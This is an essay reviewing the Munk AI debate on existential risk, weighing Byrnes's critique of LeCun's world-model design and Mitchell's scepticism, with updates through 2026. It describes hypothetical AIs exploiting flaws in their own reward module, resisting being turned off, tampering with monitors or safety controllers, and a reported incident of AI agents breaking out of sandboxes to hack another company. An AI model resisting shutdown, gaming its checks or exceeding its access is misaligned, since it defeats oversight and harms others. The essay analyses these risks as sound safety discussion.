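The ratings for heroin are Byrnes's, and those for the ordinary day are invented for illustration. A high score means a low cost, so the AI prefers heroin. Changing the weights doesn't help, because heroin gets the best possible rating on every question. Engineers would have to add something, such as a rating for freedom. If freedom has weight *w*, and the ordinary day gets 9 for it while heroin gets 0, the ordinary day wins only if 22 + 9*w* is more than 40, so *w* must be greater than 2.

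That fixes this case, but Byrnes chose it as one of a "near-infinite number" of odd situations in which such a score goes wrong. Engineers would have to think of the others before the AI did. He expects some failure of this general kind, though not necessarily one involving heroin. He says the AI might never want heroin, for much the same reason that he isn't trying to get it himself. He describes two ways such a failure could happen.

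One is through what the AI perceives. The network learned its ratings from ordinary video, and the AI may later see things that look nothing like it. Suppose the AI finds that films of happy people please it and starts making its own. It might discover that a strange visual texture gives a film an enormous score for no good reason. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Usually an outside attacker looks for them, but here the AI finds inputs that fool a part of itself. This could become dangerous if somebody tries to turn off the film, because the AI might try to stop them.

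The other is through its plans. The critic learned to predict costs from the AI's past, but an AI that can invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything in that past. Suppose it compares a million equally good plans, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve. The AI will pick the plan with the largest error in its favor, which will look better than it is by nearly five standard deviations. Byrnes notes that to the AI, this plan would seem like a clever solution that nobody had thought of.

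LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be fixed so that the AI couldn't drift towards bad behavior, but that doesn't prevent either failure. One commenter added that the AI could deliberately avoid learning about the harm it causes, which would leave the module unchanged but feed it false information. Another pointed out that in LeCun's design, the module receives the world model's internal summary of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the film trick harder. But people would then have to rate internal states they can't read, and those states would keep changing as the AI learned.

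*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, offers some evidence on plans. It studied a fast planning method that repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions to bring the predicted result closer to a goal. In a simulated maze, the predicted results kept improving while the actual results did not. The method had found actions that looked good only because the world model was wrong about them. A slower method, which samples many sequences of actions, had practically no such problem, so the problem depends heavily on how the AI searches. After the researchers trained the world model on inputs altered to cause large errors, the fast method matched or beat the slow one in a tenth of the time.

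Byrnes could cite the failure, while LeCun could cite the repair as the kind of fix his step-by-step approach promises. But these errors were in predictions about a simulated world, where the researchers could check what really happened, and nobody has a simulator that gives the correct score for kindness.

### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes anticipated the obvious defence that LeCun wrote an early sketch to get comments, and that everything in it was vague. He asks us to imagine a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people. He thinks its designers should stop all other work until they settle that question. The question might have no answer, because raising a kind mind could require a human body and a human childhood. Answering it might also take so long that someone finds a recipe for powerful, selfish AI first.

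Settling the question early makes sense only if people can already work on it. LeCun's comparison with the turbojets of 1930 suggests they can't, but his own design is specific enough for Byrnes to say what it lacks.

The paper's vagueness also limits what Byrnes can conclude from it. In the comments, he claims that its proposal will "almost definitely" lead to AIs that want to kill us, which is a strong claim to base on his own guess at what a few phrases mean. He also claims that nobody has a proposal good enough to give us strong reason to trust the result, which is easier to defend and is all he needs against LeCun. He agrees that the paper's version could be improved. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, though nobody knows what those lines are.

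Roman Leventov suggested changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). His main idea is an "Altruism Controller", which tracks how much each plan is influenced by social drives and how much by drives such as gaining power or resources. A robot's plan for reaching for a cupboard may reasonably depend mostly on saving energy, but its plans for the whole day should depend more on whether people end up happy. If selfish drives had an unusually large influence on a plan, the controller would make the AI reconsider it.

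Leventov admits that the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it. He also proposes training parts of the critic to check plans against human standards of ethics, science and reasoning, but notes that people disagree about these standards. Byrnes answers that even if only one person's opinions counted, he still wouldn't know what code to write. Separately, Leventov argues that a completely obedient robot could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, a point Tegmark might have liked.

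LeCun later answered that AI with set objectives and built-in guardrails will be safe by construction, according to *Steering the future of AI*, a conference summary by Digital Watch. The AI would have to find a plan that achieves its objective without breaking the constraints. This is an advantage where engineers can state the constraint exactly, such as a speed limit for a robot arm near people. But a rule against manipulating anyone would probably need another learned score, which would bring back Byrnes's problem.

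Guardrails of this kind also rely on good predictions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes tests of guardrails that used a world model's predictions to help restrain AI agents. The predictions could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and relying on them more didn't consistently make the agents safer. They also required much more computing and sometimes stopped the agents from finishing their tasks. The agents were LLMs, so this is only indirect evidence about LeCun's design.

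### Easy or arduous?

In a comment under his post on the debate, Byrnes wrote that LeCun considers alignment "a really easy problem with a really obvious solution". LeCun's interview with The Hub only partly supports this description. LeCun called the engineering arduous and said he had given safe design a lot of thought. He said he had a potential solution but nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works", though a moment later he added, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

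These remarks fit together if LeCun thinks that building a reliable machine is hard but deciding what goals to give it is easy. Byrnes would then have misread LeCun's view of the job as a whole, though not of the part that concerns Byrnes most. Still, an untested solution is a weak reason not to worry. LeCun's confidence makes more sense as a bet that people will give up on AI if they can't make it safe.

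### LeCun's position since the debate

LeCun has since left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build AI around world models. In *Official launch* (2026), the company announced $1.03 billion in funding and promised systems that are "controllable and safe". LeCun still dismisses the danger, telling Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

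LeCun's bet against LLMs runs until June 2028, and so far it is going badly, since they are still the leading AI systems in late 2026. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but still saw no path from them to human-level intelligence. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he noted in Seoul that October that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do untaught. He could be right about those limits and still lose the bet, because LLMs can survive without reaching human level.

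The bet matters because LeCun expected people to abandon LLMs partly because they are hard to control. If he was right in 2023 that LLMs are unsafe by nature, companies have spent three years making an unsafe design more powerful because it is useful. We would expect this from Tegmark's argument about competition, and it is evidence against LeCun's claim that people drop dangerous designs.

LeCun now describes LLMs more mildly. In the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, Park (2026) quotes him as saying that engineers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In an earlier Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted fine-tuning with making systems safe by design. He may think fine-tuning is good enough for current AI, which he says isn't smart enough to control humanity. But that defence works only as long as he is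 right about how smart AI is.

In an April 2025 post, Byrnes extended his argument to "The Era of Experience", an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, which he claimed also has an unsolved alignment problem. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their agents would maximize a reward, where LeCun's would minimize an intrinsic cost, and somebody still has to decide what earns the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's healthy heart-rate readings could improve the user's fitness or tamper with the monitor.

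In July 2026, OpenAI's LLM agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". Better security might well have prevented the incidents, and because they involved LLMs, they don't show that LeCun's own design would fail. But OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to break into another company. If the agents were following instructions, the instructions left out something important, which is the kind of failure Byrnes worries about. The leaks are also a problem for LeCun's 2023 argument, which relied on engineers keeping early systems in sandboxes while they learned how to make them safe.

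## The disagreement with Melanie Mitchell: how far off dangerous AI is, and what counts as evidence

Mitchell thinks nobody is close to building an AI powerful enough that engineers would need to make it obedient, so her position doesn't depend on LeCun's confidence that they could. In the interview with Griffiths in The Hub, she said that current systems "don't want anything" and are tools that people sometimes use in harmful ways. She said people attribute goals and intelligence to anything that uses human language, even when it has neither.

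Mitchell's example was a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She looked into the story and found that a person had guided the model throughout. GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even go online. The person asked how it would solve a CAPTCHA, suggested TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people for odd jobs, and typed everything in. This makes the story much weaker evidence that GPT-4 could act by itself. Mitchell didn't tell Griffiths whose idea the lie was, which is the detail that would interest Bengio.

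She also doubted that language models could have the kind of knowledge people have. From infancy, we act on the world to see how it works, and we learn about other people by living among them. Much of what we learn this way never gets written down, so a system that learns passively from text misses it.

Misuse was the only route to catastrophe that Mitchell found plausible, but she didn't believe AI would give anyone a powerful new way to destroy humanity, because an attack would have to get through so many layers of institutions and technology. She said complex systems are fragile but also resilient. Griffiths asked about a slower danger, in which people hand one decision after another to machines that decide better. She answered that people are a big part of what AI does, and that this wouldn't change "in any near future".

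In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes lists four propositions he would try to persuade Mitchell of: that nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years from some ability, that 30 years is within the foreseeable future, that an AI could understand what people value without caring about it, and that a threat can be real even if nobody has a validated mathematical model of it.

### Ruling out the next 30 years

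Byrnes objects to 99% confidence that an ability is more than 30 years away, and equally to 99% confidence that it is less. He points out that 30 years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of AI and people boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He agrees with Mitchell that LLMs are a dead end, but says other researchers are working on whatever she might think is missing. For example, Judea Pearl studies how machines could reason about cause and effect, and Josh Tenenbaum studies intuitive physics.

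The best reply is the record of failed predictions, which von Wendt thought was Mitchell's main evidence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. She also has an explanation for such failures. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation from early 2025, she and Narayanan discussed the "expert systems" of the 1980s. Engineers interviewed doctors and tried to turn their expertise into rules, but doctors know much that they can't put into words.

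Neural networks avoid part of that problem because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Past failures also support much less than 99% confidence, as a rough estimate from Laplace's rule of succession shows. If something has failed to happen in each of *n* years and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it won't happen in the next *m* years either. AI became a field in 1956, so by the end of 2022 it had gone 67 years without reaching human level. The chance of another 30 such years is 68/98, or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of success. Past failures alone would justify 99% confidence only after almost 3,000 years of them.

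The 31% isn't a forecast, since the rule ignores everything we know about the problem. Mitchell could reply that we know what LLMs lack, but that implies a long delay only if the missing pieces are hard to find. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, discusses how new the next paradigm would have to be. It dates modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer (the design behind LLMs) to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022 and models that reason before answering to 2024. Another discovery on the scale of these might take only a few years, while something as new as neural networks were in the 1950s might take decades.

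Expert opinion has also been unstable. According to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, scepticism about short timelines in 2025 ended when many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. 99% confidence in either direction looks unwise when opinion moves that far in a year.

### Small chances of enormous losses

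One of Byrnes's commenters thought that people who are worried only have to show that the chance of human-level AI within 20 years is above, say, 5%, while people who aren't worried have to show that it is practically zero. The commenter asked who would stake their life on that. Another reader objected that this was close to Pascal's mugging, since we also can't rule out that unimaginable suffering is happening right now, and acting on that thought could lead to some very strange priorities. The first commenter replied that a one-in-a-million risk of everyone dying amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

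The objection is strong against a probability of one in a million, because nobody can estimate such a number reliably, and if the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the expected deaths fall to eight. But suppose someone is only 99% sure that superhuman AI won't arrive within 30 years, and such an AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The risk is then one in a thousand, or 8 million expected deaths. The objection is weak in this case, since people buy insurance against one-in-a-thousand risks.

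By the same multiplication, Mitchell doesn't have to be 99% sure about dates. If she gave superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years, but thought society was resilient enough that the chance of extinction would be one in a thousand even if it arrived, her overall estimate would be one in 5,000.

Mitchell gave no number, so the 99% is Byrnes's guess at what her words imply. He understood her to say that dangerous AI would "absolutely not happen" in the foreseeable future, and von Wendt listed her probability of catastrophe as "negligible" in his table. Both are spectators' summaries, and von Wendt misreported Bengio's view in the same table. In her interview, Mitchell said that nobody could know what AI would be like in 500 years, and she limited her predictions to the present and the near future. Byrnes's guess would be fair if her whole case were about timing, but she also made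 the resilience argument.

### How far ahead people plan

Byrnes argues that 30 years is foreseeable because people plan that far ahead all the time. Discussions of climate change routinely cover 2053 and 2100, and the climate would be worse today if nobody had paid for research on renewable energy more than 30 years ago. People also save for retirement and build infrastructure on this timescale, and one American military programme has plans that run into the 2080s.

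A sceptic could answer that climate planners can estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, whereas someone trying in 1993 to make the AI of 2023 safe might have prepared for expert systems. Saving for retirement is a better comparison, because people do it without knowing how long they will live or what they will need, but they do know that money will help. Byrnes would have to show that some safety work done now will be useful whatever kind of AI arrives.

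That is an objection to acting early, but the resolution was only about whether the threat exists. If Mitchell meant the next ten years by "foreseeable", Byrnes's point wouldn't change her prediction, because the two of them would have been talking about different periods.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Byrnes thinks the phrase "common sense" covers two different things: facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and moral norms, such as that it's bad to murder your friend and take his stuff. Some sociopaths have a good grasp of the facts and know the norms perfectly well, but the norms don't motivate them. Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers make a specific effort to prevent it and find new technical ideas.

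Mitchell had taken a different view two years earlier, when she argued against Stuart Russell in the Munk Debates podcast debate *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021). Russell supported the motion in the title. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. She said it would be wrong to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task, because it would lack common sense that even people have. Russell answered that a powerful system could have harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good".

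The listener thought Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many kinds of goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something that includes being friendly or helpful. One reader added that a machine might fully understand what its makers had wanted and still not change its goals to match, just as people learn what their parents wanted them to want and keep their own goals.

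The reader's point seems right. Mitchell's argument applies to a machine too stupid to realise that nobody wants the universe burned up. If a machine realises this and burns it up anyway, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it any less powerful.

Mitchell's best reply would be that in practice an AI may learn to do what people mean as it learns what they mean. A chatbot does, because human workers choose the better of several of its answers and engineers use those choices to train it further. But that training is a specific effort, which Byrnes says is necessary, and it doesn't show how the system would behave in situations where nobody has rated its answers.

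In The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that perhaps one of the most important differences between people and LLMs is that people care about the consequences of their actions. She writes that the success of LLMs has encouraged a belief that intelligence can exist apart from bodies, emotions and caring, and she presents their strange errors as evidence that they don't understand things the way we do. Yet she also credits large AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If those systems care about nothing, as she believes of LLMs, then a machine can be very good at some difficult things without caring, which supports Byrnes. Whether a machine could run a company or plan a war without caring is still an open question.

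### The alien fleet

In his last proposition, which is about evidence, Byrnes imagines that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer to Earth every year. Everyone would agree that the aliens might wipe us out, he writes, though nobody could justify this with a mathematical model already tested against data. In a footnote, he considers fitting a model to past cases of one species on Earth wiping out another, but the fleet is so different that applying the model to it would be questionable. If the model did count as validated, he argues, it should count for advanced AI too, which will probably have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

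The commenter who wanted several space agencies to confirm the path of Byrnes's meteor was asking for calculations that independent groups can check, which is a lower standard than a perfect model. Another commenter replied that people would still treat the meteor as an existential threat even if, until five years before the impact, astronomers could say only that they couldn't rule it out. The first commenter doubted that anything could stop all the world's astronomers from doing the calculation.

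Byrnes is right that we wouldn't wait for a model before responding to the fleet, but that is because anyone with a telescope could see the ships. Mitchell's complaint is that we have no comparable evidence that superhuman AI is coming. The fleet analogy therefore helps Byrnes only with people who already accept that superhuman AI may be coming.

It's also unclear how much evidence Mitchell was asking for. Byrnes writes that she "seems to be demanding" validated models that would give a probability of extinction. In the interview, she said only that she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people. More recently she has asked for better experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and discusses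 a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. (It was reading its questioners' body language, much as GPT-4 had followed a person's prompts in the CAPTCHA story.) Although such experiments can show what an existing system does and why, they can't settle what a future system would do, so anyone who accepts only this kind of evidence will have to wait until that system exists.

### An argument without a scenario

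In the comments, Byrnes gave the short argument he uses instead of a model. He argues that we are on a path to AIs that are like a new intelligent species. Like people, they will be able to understand what is going on, make plans and invent tools, but they will be faster and able to copy themselves. Nobody has a great plan for finding out whether they have our interests at heart. If we ask, they will probably say yes, and we won't know if it's true. Eventually there will be billions or trillions of them, with as many robot bodies. He thinks extinction "should be at least on the table" by then, and probably much earlier.

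One reader complained that Bengio and Tegmark were vague, and that people need clear scenarios of how a catastrophe would happen step by step. Byrnes said this raised tricky problems of communication. Another reader took him to mean that people would find flaws in any specific scenario, and asked whether the alternative was to say that the AI will find a way because it's really smart, which the reader thought sounded very unconvincing. Byrnes answered that scenarios belong in long discussions, and that in a debate he only wants to show that the danger is worth considering. He also passed on a story by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose colleague answered "whirling knives" when Carlsmith asked late one night how to imagine AI killing us.

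The reader called Byrnes's short argument the most convincing version, but still doubted that people would get to billions of AIs without first making them safe enough not to wipe us out. This objection is serious because the number of AIs would grow gradually and problems should show up early. But the objection fails if AIs behave well only while they are weak, which is what Byrnes fears about LeCun's design. The short argument serves Byrnes's purpose in a debate, but it can't support his estimate of more than 10%. He says that getting to probabilities is "much more of a slog".

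### Resilience

None of the four propositions answers Mitchell's argument that society's many layers would protect it. Byrnes comes closest when he lists the balance between attack and defence among the subjects a proper estimate would have to cover, and when he recommends writing by Holden Karnofsky and an interview with Carl Shulman on how AI could overpower us.

A direct answer could be that these layers depend on people. Hospitals, courts and power companies absorb shocks because their staff notice problems and respond. Unlike a storm, an intelligent opponent could adapt to that response, or wait until the staff depended on it. And if companies and governments replace their staff with AI, as Tegmark expects, AI will be running the layers that are supposed to protect us from it.

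Mitchell would presumably say that AI won't be autonomous enough for any of this soon. So her resilience argument depends on her view of timelines when the threat is an AI with its own aims. It depends less on that view for misuse, because a person with a dangerous tool still has to get past everyone else.

### LLMs since 2023

Byrnes and Mitchell agreed in 2023 that LLMs were a dead end, and the models have improved enormously since then. Some of the clearest progress is in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the unit distance conjecture, which geometers had tried to settle for 80 years. Two results that Anthropic's AI had found in cryptanalysis (code-breaking) followed in July, and OpenAI added ten more mathematical results in August. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which lists these results, puts AI's best mathematical work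 at the level of PhD researchers.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell had complained that AI companies rely on flawed benchmarks. Models may have seen the questions in training, or may get the right answer for the wrong reason. New mathematical results avoid both problems, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist and mathematicians can check every step. Another of her complaints still applies, which is that the tasks easiest to measure are the least like real professional work, an argument she quotes from Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Mathematics is also mostly written down, so we would expect an LLM's lack of a body to matter least there.

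Byrnes has barely changed his mind. In June 2026 he wrote that he basically stood by an old post about LLMs, except that he regretted the word "plateau". He thinks LLMs may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at other, very important things, even with much more reinforcement learning. He compared them to chess engines, which also keep getting better but aren't going to take over the world. He would bet that LLMs won't take over the world or kill everyone, though he finds it hard to be sure. He expects a different kind of AI to do it in "probably 5–25 years", though it could be sooner or later than that.

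He also thinks LLMs "are (and will always be) worse than humans" at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. One reader agreed about the models of 2026, but saw a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AI over the next several years. Byrnes's claim is only about LLMs, so it doesn't strictly contradict what he wanted to tell Mitchell. But he warns against being 99% confident about the next 30 years, and "always" is a stronger claim than that. Results like those in mathematics make it harder to defend. He has never published his full case against LLMs and doesn't plan to, so readers can't check whether it justifies such certainty.

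Mitchell's views have changed more. In her conversation with Narayanan, she said that AI lacked memories of its own experiences and awareness of its own thinking. In her talk that evening, she had described ChatGPT failing to draw a room without an elephant. Narayanan mentioned that new image generators, released in the past week or so, no longer seemed to have the problem, and she replied that she had to update her talk "every three days now". In March 2026 she told Riley, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), that LLMs didn't "yet" have the world models they would need to handle novelty. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought a body made learning more efficient. She still objected to people who call AI "devious" or "scheming", and to politicians who make policy on that basis. But she also said that the disagreements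 over timelines and risks show how uncertain things are, which is close to what Byrnes wanted her to accept.

Her essay that June describes AI's intelligence as "jagged", meaning that a model can do advanced mathematics and then fail at something similar that looks much easier. She explained in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that the journal chose the title and that she had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", so the subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs", may not mean that she had become more alarmed.

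In the essay, she also discusses the view that LLMs are a cultural technology rather than individual minds, and that they change society gradually, as the printing press and the library did. In a book review from May 2025, Mitchell had noted that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. She and Byrnes disagree most clearly here, because his short argument begins with a new species. They could both be right, since he is describing future AI and she is mostly describing LLMs.

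But the comparison with a library is becoming less apt. In 2023, Mitchell could show that a person had directed everything GPT-4 did in the CAPTCHA story. Nobody was directing OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if they had no desires of their own, as she says of LLMs, they did something their makers presumably didn't want.
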